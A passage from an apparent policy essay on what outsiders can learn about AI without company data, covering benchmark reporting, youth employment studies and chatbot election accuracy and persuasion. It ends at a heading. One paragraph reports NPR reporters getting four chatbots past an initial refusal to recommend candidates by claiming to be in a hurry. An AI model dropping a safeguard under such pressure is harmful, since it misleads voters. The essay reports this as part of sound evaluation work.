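OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified after concluding that it no longer meaningfully measured software ability. Anthropic continued to report it, including for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI may have had good reasons to stop, since a flawed test can mislead people for years. But when each company decides which benchmarks to report, buyers lose a way to compare models, and they can't easily tell whether a company dropped a test because it was no longer informative or because the results were inconvenient.

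A leaderboard can have a similar problem when it retires models. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to users, while officially listing only 47 as retired. Users' requests change over time, so a retired model's score reflects an older mix of tasks. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking. Arena had retired about 88% of models with downloadable weights and 80% of closed ones. That difference is small, so retiring models without notice seems a more serious fault than treating the two groups unequally.

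### Faults that independence would not cure

Academic benchmarks have many of the same defects. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. It describes nine groups of problems, including poor documentation, biased data, questions that leak into training data, tests that don't measure what their names suggest, and failure to separate real differences from noise. The researchers work at the European Commission's research centre, which doesn't sell AI models.

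Their review can't show how common these defects are, because they started from well-known critiques, followed the citations, and kept only papers mainly about benchmarks' faults. But it shows that a benchmark can be poor without any company controlling it. FrontierMath's errors are another example, since expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems.

Companies have also published unflattering results about their own products. When OpenAI released GDPval, a test of professional tasks, in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. A company that only wanted to make its own products look good would not have published that result. Tests on which every model does badly are weaker evidence of candour, because the company can later advertise its improvement on a low score.

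An independent operator with the right rules could prevent most of the faults that come from control. It could publish every attempt, test all models under the same conditions, withhold the answers from every developer, and announce in advance when it will retire a test. Arena is run by an outside body that still allowed the private testing, so the rules matter as much as the operator. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns about private evaluators that hide parts of their method, and about models that overfit to the kinds of request popular on Arena.

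Independent control of a benchmark would not correct a wrong answer key, make a multiple-choice exam measure job performance, or stop a model from recognising a test. An outsider might also be worse than the company at getting the best performance from an unfamiliar model. Fixing these problems requires better test design and sometimes more access to the model.

### A comparison that could decide the matter

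The known cases can't show how much company control distorts scores on average, because they drew attention for being newsworthy and may not be typical. Epoch's result for o3 was far below OpenAI's, while the ARC Prize Foundation's result for Astra nearly matched the developer's.

In a better study, several companies and an outside body would agree on a list of tests before anyone had seen the results. Each company would run the tests in its usual way on its own new model and on its rivals' public models, and the outside body would repeat every test on the same versions under uniform conditions.

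Suppose a company reports 80% for its own model and 70% for a rival's, and the outside body measures 77% and 71%. The company has overstated its own score by 3 points and understated the rival's by 1, a bias of 4 points in its favour. A single result like this could be noise. If the average bias over many models and tests were close to zero, control would seem to do little harm to the scores themselves. A consistently positive average would support the critics. Repeating the exercise with academic benchmarks and their creators' published scores would show how much of the gap is ordinary error.

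Researchers could also use the agreed list to see which results each company left out of its announcement, and whether they were the worst ones. They would then have to compare both sets of scores with an outcome that matters to users, such as how often each model completes real software tasks for a customer, to learn which set is more useful.

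## Jobs: what can be learned with and without the companies' data

AI's effect on employment is probably the one outsiders are best placed to measure. Payroll firms and statistical agencies know who has a job, and often the worker's age and occupation, and they can publish their findings without an AI company's permission. Outsiders can therefore find out whether employers are hiring fewer young programmers, but they struggle to tell whether AI is the reason without the AI companies' usage records.

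### Three kinds of evidence

Task tests measure whether AI can do a profession's work. The best known is OpenAI's GDPval. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in each occupation then compared a model's answer with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. AI systems matched or beat the professionals nearly half of the time in OpenAI's 2025 tests, according to the Stanford paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026).

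A high score on GDPval shows which jobs AI could change, but not what employers will do. If a model writes market reports as well as an analyst, an employer might lay off the analyst, ask for twice as many reports, or keep the analyst to check the model's work. OpenAI also chose the occupations and the scoring method, so GDPval has the same conflict of interest as other company-run benchmarks.

Usage data record what people ask AI to do. The main public source is the Anthropic Economic Index, which estimates the share of Claude use that relates to each task in a standard American list of occupations. Claude itself classifies the conversations, labeling them "automative" if the user hands over the task and "augmentative" if the user works on it with the model. The first release that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, from March 2025, covered only the consumer product. Later releases also cover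 use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software.

Anthropic publishes totals and keeps the conversations private, so outsiders can use the index but cannot check how the conversations were classified. The index also covers only one company's customers. It may count a student's request for help with an accounting exercise as accounting work, and the totals don't show whether an accountant lost a job.

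Employment records show what happened to workers. Government household surveys cover the whole population, but they include few people of any one age in any one occupation. Payroll firms have data on far more workers, and have it sooner, but only for their own customers. Like AI companies, they are also private firms that decide who can use their data. ADP, which handles payroll for firms employing over 26 million American workers, gave Brynjolfsson and colleagues anonymised records and also helps to fund their laboratory. It can review their paper to prevent the disclosure of confidential information, which is a narrower right than a veto over the findings, and it has less at stake in the answer than an AI company. But other researchers can't obtain the underlying records from the Stanford team to repeat the work.

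### What a gap between occupations can show

Most studies of AI and jobs first rank occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or help with. Telephone customer service ranks high and roofing ranks low. Researchers then compare how employment has changed in high-exposure and low-exposure occupations since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Suppose the exposed occupations went from 100 workers to 95, while the other occupations went from 100 to 103. If the exposed group had grown like the others, it would also have had 103 workers, so it ended 8 workers, or about 7.8%, below that level (95 divided by 103 is 0.922). This gap measures AI's effect only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI.

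A rise in interest rates could produce the same numbers even if AI had no effect. Suppose 80% of the exposed jobs, and none of the other jobs, are at employers that depend on cheap borrowing. If higher rates leave those employers with 93 workers for every 100 they had, while all other employers grow to 103, the exposed group ends at 0.8 × 93 + 0.2 × 103 = 95 and the other group ends at 103.

Earlier over-hiring could produce the same result. Suppose employers in the exposed occupations had hired too many people during the pandemic and needed only 92 of their 100 workers. If they shed the extra 8 and their need for workers then grew by 3%, as it did elsewhere, they would end with about 95.

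Researchers can test such explanations. If interest rates were the cause, the gap should disappear when researchers compare only occupations that are equally sensitive to rates. If over-hiring was the cause, the gap should stop growing once the extra workers have gone. Neither test needs data from an AI company, but the two groups always differ in some other way that researchers have not thought of or cannot measure.

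### Young workers in the United States

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this method to between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They followed the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and divided occupations into five groups by exposure. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

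Total employment at these firms for people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss, so the 19% figure isn't the share of young people's jobs that AI has eliminated. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The decline among young workers in exposed jobs came mostly from reduced hiring, as those already in these jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them.

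According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in 2025. In the new version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations at firms they could follow back to 2018. The gap for the youngest workers was 17.9 points, or 17.8 after adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates. The sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. But the gap kept widening after rates peaked, which the interest-rate explanation doesn't predict.

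Over-hiring explains some of the decline, but probably not all of it. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had erased the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 or so came later.

Education is a harder problem. When the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap fell from 18 points to 9. Payroll records can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect.

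Anthropic's data help a little here. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to Claude. In occupations one standard deviation higher on that measure, employment growth was about 10 points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds and almost the same among workers over 50. Interest rates or education wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. The fall was also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most. But both comparisons are between groups of workers, so neither shows whether the firms that stopped hiring were the ones using AI.

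It is also unclear how far the finding applies outside ADP's customers. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only about 2 in a large government survey, where it was not statistically different from zero. The two sources gave very similar results in professional, information and financial services, and differed mainly in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may account for some of the difference. Or young people who would once have joined ADP's customers, which are mostly larger firms, may have found jobs at small firms instead.

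Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call their results early indicators, without claiming that AI caused the gap. They have also changed their headline measure. Earlier versions emphasised estimates that adjusted for events at each firm, which gave 13% and then 16%. Those estimates proved sensitive to later corrections in the data, so the 19% comes from the simpler comparison, which would have given 15% for July 2025. The newer measure is easier to understand, but it leaves more room for the explanations that the adjustment was meant to exclude.

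### France and Canada

The French evidence looks similar for hiring. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But departures from permanent jobs also fell, and firms that reported using AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms.

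These findings are compatible. A firm with 100 staff that hires 10 people a year and loses 10 stays the same size. If only 7 leave and it hires only 7, it still has 100 staff, but three fewer applicants get jobs. A researcher who looked only at headcount would see no change.

Remote work is another possible explanation for the French result. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and notes that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. Employers may be avoiding beginners because they are hard to train remotely. In the American data, the gap for young workers also appeared in AI-exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work is unlikely to fully explain the American gap.

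Statistics Canada reached a more sceptical conclusion. It examined labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, and from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. Hiring therefore fell more in the jobs less exposed to AI, the opposite of the American pattern.

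In coding jobs, by contrast, the hiring rate fell by about a quarter, from 2.5% to 1.9%. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that the rate had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have been correcting for over-hiring. He also said that American tariffs and sudden changes in immigration made AI's effect hard to isolate.

The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work since 2019 than those in less exposed ones, while workers in both kinds of occupation have lost or left jobs at about the same rates. Part of that period came before ChatGPT, so the finding may partly reflect the pandemic.

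### Counting layoffs

The simplest measure is a count of the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month, so even if every attribution were correct, AI would account for a very small share.

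There are good reasons to suspect that companies both overstate and understate AI's role in job cuts. A company that blames AI for a cut can look modern to investors, even if the real reason is weak sales. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies made for other reasons. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI because they fear a public backlash. The DG Trésor paper also says that empirical studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

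The larger problem is that a layoff count misses people who were never hired. An Irish government report, as described by Gizmodo, found that employers had adjusted to AI mainly through hiring, as in the American and French studies. Layoffs could stay close to zero while many graduates struggled to find a first job. A layoff count also leaves out the jobs that AI creates. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its previous trend.

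### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies measured different things.

| Source | What it measured | For whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Number of full-time workers at ADP's customers | US workers aged 22–25 | 19% shortfall in exposed jobs |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Permanent hires, departures and firms' total staff | Young workers, and firms by AI use, in France | Less hiring in exposed jobs; no clear difference in firms' total staff |
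| Statistics Canada | Hiring and departure rates in a household survey | Canadian workers aged 15–64, with separate results for ages 15–29 | Youth hiring fell more in less exposed jobs |
| Goldman Sachs | Layoffs that companies blamed on AI | Workers who lost jobs | 208,000 in three and a half years |

The difference in age groups probably matters a lot. The Canadian group, aged 15 to 29, includes teenagers with part-time shop jobs and 29-year-olds with several years of experience, whereas the American gap is largest for full-time workers in their early twenties. The studies also define exposure differently. The main American measure is based on whether AI could do or speed up a task, while Statistics Canada also considers whether AI is likely to help the worker or replace them. A graphic designer and a surgeon might both use AI often but fall into different groups under the Canadian definition.

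The countries themselves may also differ. American firms may have adopted AI faster, and Canada faced tariffs and a rapid change in population. To find out, researchers would need to analyze each country's records using the same age groups, exposure measure and outcome. That would cost little compared with collecting new data, and no AI company would have to agree to it.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

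AI companies also employ economists to study their usage data. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. This contributed to at least two members of the economics team leaving, according to the opening of the report, which is reproduced in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

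One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 after working on a study of how people use ChatGPT. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, citing Wired's sources, reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Cunningham now works on AI capabilities and evaluation methods at METR.

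OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. According to Particle News's summary, the company said its research had grown under its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and still gave the public and policymakers rigorous analysis. After Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions to problems with AI as well as identify them. The economists reported to OpenAI's head of global affairs, whose work includes influencing policy. OpenAI has since described a programme that brings outside economists onto the team part-time to lead their own work.

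The accusation is serious but hard to assess from outside, because the sources were anonymous and a company can have good reasons not to publish a weak study. But publishing many papers doesn't show that the company held none back. A public list of studies, with each question and method registered before anyone saw the results, would let readers see which studies the company began but never published. OpenAI could keep such a list without releasing any user data.

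A company may not always want to understate job losses. Some experts quoted in the debate suspect that predictions of mass unemployment help to sell AI, since employers would pay a lot for a product that can replace an employee. A company's economists could be under pressure to make the effects look small to voters and large to investors, and outsiders can't correct for a bias if they don't know its direction.

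### Three proposals for better data

**Mandatory reporting of AI-related layoffs.** In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on the jobs they cut, filled or left vacant because of AI. Including vacancies is meant to capture lost jobs that never appear in a layoff count. Like the FRONTIER AI Act, the bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it.

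Since March 2025, the form that employers in New York State must file before a large layoff has included a box for technological innovation or automation. Early press reports found that no employer had ticked it. AI may have played no part in those layoffs, but employers have little to gain by saying that it did, and the state can't easily prove that it did.

Large firms could probably handle the paperwork of reporting how many jobs they lost because of AI, and privacy is a small concern if they report only totals. The main objection is that even managers may not know the number when their company reorganises a department, buys an AI system and loses a customer in the same quarter. Reporting could still be useful if officials treat the answers as employers' opinions and compare them with payroll records.

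The proposal to add **new questions to official surveys** is the furthest along. By July 2026 Statistics Canada had figures on how many workers in each profession use generative AI (Wilson, 2026, *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?*). In early 2026 the Banque de France asked some 7,000 firms how intensively they use AI and what effects they expect. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees already used generative AI, and that firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. The US Census Bureau asks businesses about AI in its regular survey of business trends.

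These surveys seldom combine everything researchers need. The American business survey doesn't break down employment in detail by age and occupation, while the monthly household survey includes too few young people in each occupation for precise estimates. A larger sample would fix this but would be expensive, and longer questionnaires discourage people from answering. Workers may also hide their use of AI from an employer, or not realise that their software contains it. Privacy is less of a problem because statistical agencies have long experience of keeping answers confidential.

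**Securely linking usage data to employment records** would provide the most information, but it is the least developed approach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not do it because ADP had removed firm names from its data. In 2022, Congress authorised a pilot of a National Secure Data Service to help researchers link confidential government records. This could serve as a model, but no law requires AI companies to contribute their data.

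AI use can be linked to payroll records without anyone reading users' conversations. The AI company could send a statistical agency one line per business customer, with the month, the number of active users and the share of requests in each broad type of work. The agency would match this to the firm's payroll and replace the firm's name with a code. Approved researchers would analyze the data on the agency's computers. Agency staff would check every table before release and remove any result based on so few firms that a reader could identify one.

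Even this would worry some people. Business customers may not want the government to know which AI tools they buy, and AI companies would regard customer lists as trade secrets. Workers might fear that their employer could learn whether they use AI, so the law should allow the data to be used only for statistics. The system would be expensive to set up, and it would still miss people who use a personal account at work. These objections seem manageable for monthly totals, but they would be much stronger if researchers asked for the text of conversations, which they rarely need to study employment.

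### What data would settle the dispute

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover every worker in the economy, at frequent intervals, and include age and occupation. Such data would show whether young people who no longer get jobs at ADP's customers are finding them elsewhere, which would largely settle whether the gap exists across the whole economy. Governments could assemble much of this data from tax and social insurance records if employers also reported each worker's occupation.

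Usage data linked to firms' hiring records would show whether hiring falls at a firm after it starts using AI, and whether it falls most in the jobs where the firm uses it. That wouldn't be enough to show that AI caused the fall, because firms that adopt AI early may already differ from others. A struggling firm might buy AI to save money and would have hired fewer people anyway, while a successful one might buy it because it has money to spend and would have hired more anyway.

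An experiment could measure how AI agents affect hiring. Suppose an AI company has 2,000 business customers who want a new system of AI agents. It gives the system to a randomly chosen half now and to the rest a year later, and a statistical agency tracks hiring at all of them. After a year, 70% of the first group use such agents heavily, compared with 30% of the second group, where some firms have bought a rival product. The first group has hired 9.2 young workers per 100 staff and the second has hired 10. The difference of 0.8 comes from a 40-point difference in heavy use, so heavy use reduced hiring by about 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 young workers per 100 staff at the firms that became heavy users because they got the system early.

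The agency, not the AI company, would have to register the plan and publish the result. The experiment should also happen soon, because comparison firms become harder to find as more firms adopt AI.

Researchers could also capture effects on other employers by offering the system early to most firms in some randomly chosen towns and to none in others. If young people's total employment fell in the first group of towns, AI would be reducing the number of jobs available to them. If hiring fell at the firms that adopted AI but rose at others nearby, much of the American gap could be a change in where young people work.

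## Elections: what outsiders can test and what only the platforms can see

Because ballots are secret, even an AI company can't look up how someone voted after talking to its chatbot. Anyone can ask a chatbot questions, so outsiders can test whether it answers voters accurately and impartially. They can also run experiments on whether a chatbot can change people's votes. It is much harder to establish whether chatbots changed votes in a real election, and outsiders mostly can't do so without the companies' data.

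### How well chatbots answer voters

Before the October 2025 election in the Netherlands, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four well-known chatbots with two online voting guides, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. These guides ask people about policies and show which parties agree with them most. According to the authority's *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) names the parties as the far-right PVV, at 30%, and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, at 25%.

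The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that chatbots almost never suggested some parties, such as the Christian Democrats, even to voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly. The voting guides may not be neutral either, because someone chose their questions and decided how to weigh the answers, but that might explain only small disagreements with the chatbots, not the near absence of whole parties. In Hungary, Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) found ChatGPT and Gemini similarly unreliable when researchers gave them sets of beliefs that matched the parties' positions.

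In the United States, several groups tested chatbots before the November 2026 midterms. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers the two AI products that American voters are most likely to encounter, ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a broader test of news questions by the company Forum AI. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested chatbots for the Washington Post in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, using an address in every American county. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a study that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned and NPR reported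 on.

| Test | Chatbots and questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States United, autumn 2025 and early 2026 | ChatGPT and Google AI; 497 answers, then 402 | Errors in 8.2% and 6.9% of answers, then in none |
| Forum AI, published May 2026 | Four chatbots; over 3,100 questions, only some about elections | A factual error in nearly 36% of election answers |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026 | Six models; 2,400 answers about ten states | Of English answers to ordinary questions, 12% wrong or outdated and 16% incomplete |
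| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Seven chatbots; questions on how to vote | 13.9% wrong or outdated; 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| Schaul and Duncan, published October 2026 | Six chatbots; over 3,000 voter guides | No congressional district named in 48%; the wrong one in 22% of the rest |

The error rates differ so much partly because the tests counted different things. States United counted only verifiable factual errors, so an answer could pass even if it left out most of the candidates. ChatGPT's list was incomplete in 88.9% of queries about who was running for governor. At least 79 of the 402 later answers were just lists of links, which can hardly contain a factual error. The improvement is probably real, but the second round covered three states and the first six, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

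De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where models were most likely to fail. They asked each question once, which gave 150 ordinary English answers per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 64%, too far below GPT-5.5 for chance to be a likely explanation. Every model did worse in Spanish, and the average fell from 71% to 55%.

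Repeated testing would help, since the results of a single test can be out of date within weeks. The *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) shows that outsiders can do it. Its researchers gave 12 models a fixed survey of over 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024. Using a fixed survey makes changes easy to see, but doesn't let researchers follow up on a surprising answer. Without a safe harbour, testers who send this many requests may also lose their accounts.

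### The companies' own election reports

The election reports from the two main developers don't give error rates that can be compared with these results. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) mostly describes policies and partnerships, but Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 99.8% of 600 prompts that tested its election policy, and searched the web for 95% of questions about the midterms.

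Those scores are compatible with the 64% that outsiders measured for the same model. A model can refuse to write propaganda, search the web as intended, and still pass on a wrong deadline from a bad page. Schaul and Duncan found a similar error in ChatGPT, which put a Georgia county in the wrong congressional district after citing a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated.

Both companies added voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation, in the autumn. De la Fuente and colleagues had collected answers in June, so their results don't show whether this helped. Schaul and Duncan found that the partnerships had not prevented significant errors. OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled requests for voter guides after the Post contacted them, which suggests that outside tests can bring quick corrections.

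Anthropic objected that Innovating for the Public Good had done part of its testing through the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may be inactive. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the consumer product and found similar answers. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for five of the six models they tested. Testing the consumer product is slower but would remove the objection.

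A second objection concerned NPR's own test. Its reporters posed as three New York voters, a liberal, a conservative and an independent, and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again, four gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative. OpenAI replied that an experiment designed to draw out a particular response doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude.

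Only Anthropic could produce that figure, and it needs careful interpretation. It represents at most about 25 of the 250,000 conversations that *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) drew from one week in late September. *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 0.51% of American conversations were about elections or voting at that time, compared with more than 5% on Election Day. People were also much more likely to ask for help deciding in lesser-known contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, than in prominent ones.

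The measured share of political conversations also depends on how politics is defined. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of data Anthropic released, puts politics at about half a percent of American conversations. Anthropic's broader definition, which includes public policy and social issues, gives 5.75%. To estimate how many voters a chatbot misled, a researcher would need the number who asked, the share who got a wrong answer, and the share who acted on it. Outsiders can measure the error rate, but they depend on the company for the number who asked.

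### Whether a chatbot can change a vote

Two large studies published in December 2025 tested AI persuasion directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in Science, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants talked to a model instructed to change their minds, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements of a political opinion. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

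Chatbots told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by about 8.3 points, and those told to present plenty of facts and evidence moved them by almost 11, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Further training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from roughly 80% to 60% when the researchers told it to rely on facts.

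These results limit what tests of an ordinary chatbot can show. A campaign could give the same model different instructions or retrain it, and only the company and the campaign might know.

The other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, 2025), randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the American conversations moved people by "a couple of percentage points", more than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The largest American shift was nearly four points, among Trump supporters who talked to the AI arguing for Kamala Harris. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, and largest in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts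 ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. That fits Anthropic's finding about where people ask for help deciding, because voters who know little about a question have fewer reasons to resist an argument.

The comparison with advertisements needs care because a conversation usually takes longer. In the experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, participants spent 30 to 60 seconds watching a human advocate or up to 500 seconds talking to a chatbot. The extra time could explain part of any larger effect from the chatbot.

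The effects would probably be smaller in a real campaign. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants in the Nature study knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effects might not carry over to real politics. The participants were also paid, whereas many voters would avoid a chatbot campaigning for the other side. In a real campaign, both sides can use AI, and people hear from friends, candidates and the news between talking to a chatbot and voting.

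Other evidence suggests the effects would not vanish entirely. In the Science study, participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven. In the Nature study, part of the effect remained a month later. Real users may also trust a chatbot more when they don't expect it to argue. The experiments show that a chatbot told to persuade can move stated preferences by a few points, which makes an effect on votes plausible. They can't show how many voters have such conversations or whether the effects of rival chatbots cancel out.

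### The numbers needed to find an effect

Suppose an election is evenly split and researchers want to know whether a chatbot raised one candidate's share from 50% to 51%. They randomly give one group the chatbot and withhold it from another. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of people they need in each group is

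*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.51 × 0.49) / 0.01² ≈ 39,200.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a half-point shift requires about 157,000 people in each group.

Persuasion experiments need far fewer people because researchers can ask participants to rate their preference on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. If people's second answers typically differ by 10 points from what their first answers would predict, about 400 people in each group are enough to detect a 2-point shift.

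The effect is also diluted in a real election because only some voters use chatbots. *Polistemics* (2026), a study of models' answers about German and Dutch politics, cites an estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI during the British election of 2024. If a chatbot raised a candidate's share by 2 points among that 13% and had no effect on anyone else, the overall shift would be 0.26 points. Detecting that shift by comparing two random groups of voters would take about 580,000 people in each. Researchers would need fewer people if they recruited only chatbot users, but only the company that runs the chatbot can easily find those users.

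Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't would be misleading, however large the groups, because the two groups differ in age, education and interest in politics. An outsider can pay volunteers to use or avoid a chatbot, but only the company can randomly vary what millions of its users see. Facebook ran such an experiment on its own users during the 2010 American elections. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) found that showing people which friends had said they voted raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points. The researchers could check turnout because public records show who voted, but those records don't show whom people voted for. To measure effects on the choice of candidate, even a company would have to rely on surveys or official results by area.

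### The Meta studies of the 2020 election

Outsiders have come closest to this kind of evidence through a partnership with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics who worked with Meta's researchers. The academics took no pay from Meta, registered their plans in advance, and had the final say over the text of the main papers. Meta covered the costs, ran the experiments on its platforms, and kept control of the raw data.

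Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithm-ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part in the experiment over three months. Those with the newest-first feed spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. In another experiment, Allcott and colleagues (2024) paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election. Leaving Facebook may have reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the effect did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance. Nearly 20,000 Facebook users took part, and only some of them left for the full six weeks, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on votes.

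The project also had an outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model for future studies. Meta's staff understood the company's data far better than the academics did, and how they presented the options influenced which studies went ahead. Outsiders can't ask for records they don't know exist, and a company has little reason to mention all of them. METR's team at Anthropic may face the same problem, although it has much broader access.

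In a 2024 dispute, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a letter to Science that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The changes came partway through the feed experiment and affected the group that kept the usual feed. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the changes cut views of misinformation by about a quarter.

Suppose posts from untrustworthy sources normally make up 4% of both kinds of feed, and the emergency changes cut this to 3% in the ranked feed. The experiment would then show less misinformation in the ranked feed, and readers might credit the ordinary algorithm with an improvement that came from the temporary changes.

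Meta had publicly announced emergency measures in 2020, and the experiment remains a valid comparison with the feed as it worked that autumn. But when the first papers appeared, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to evidence that the main features of its platforms do little by themselves to cause harmful polarisation. That broader claim is about ordinary times, so the emergency changes matter a lot. A dated log of every change to the feed, published with the papers, would have let readers judge their effect.

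### Access as a legal right in Europe

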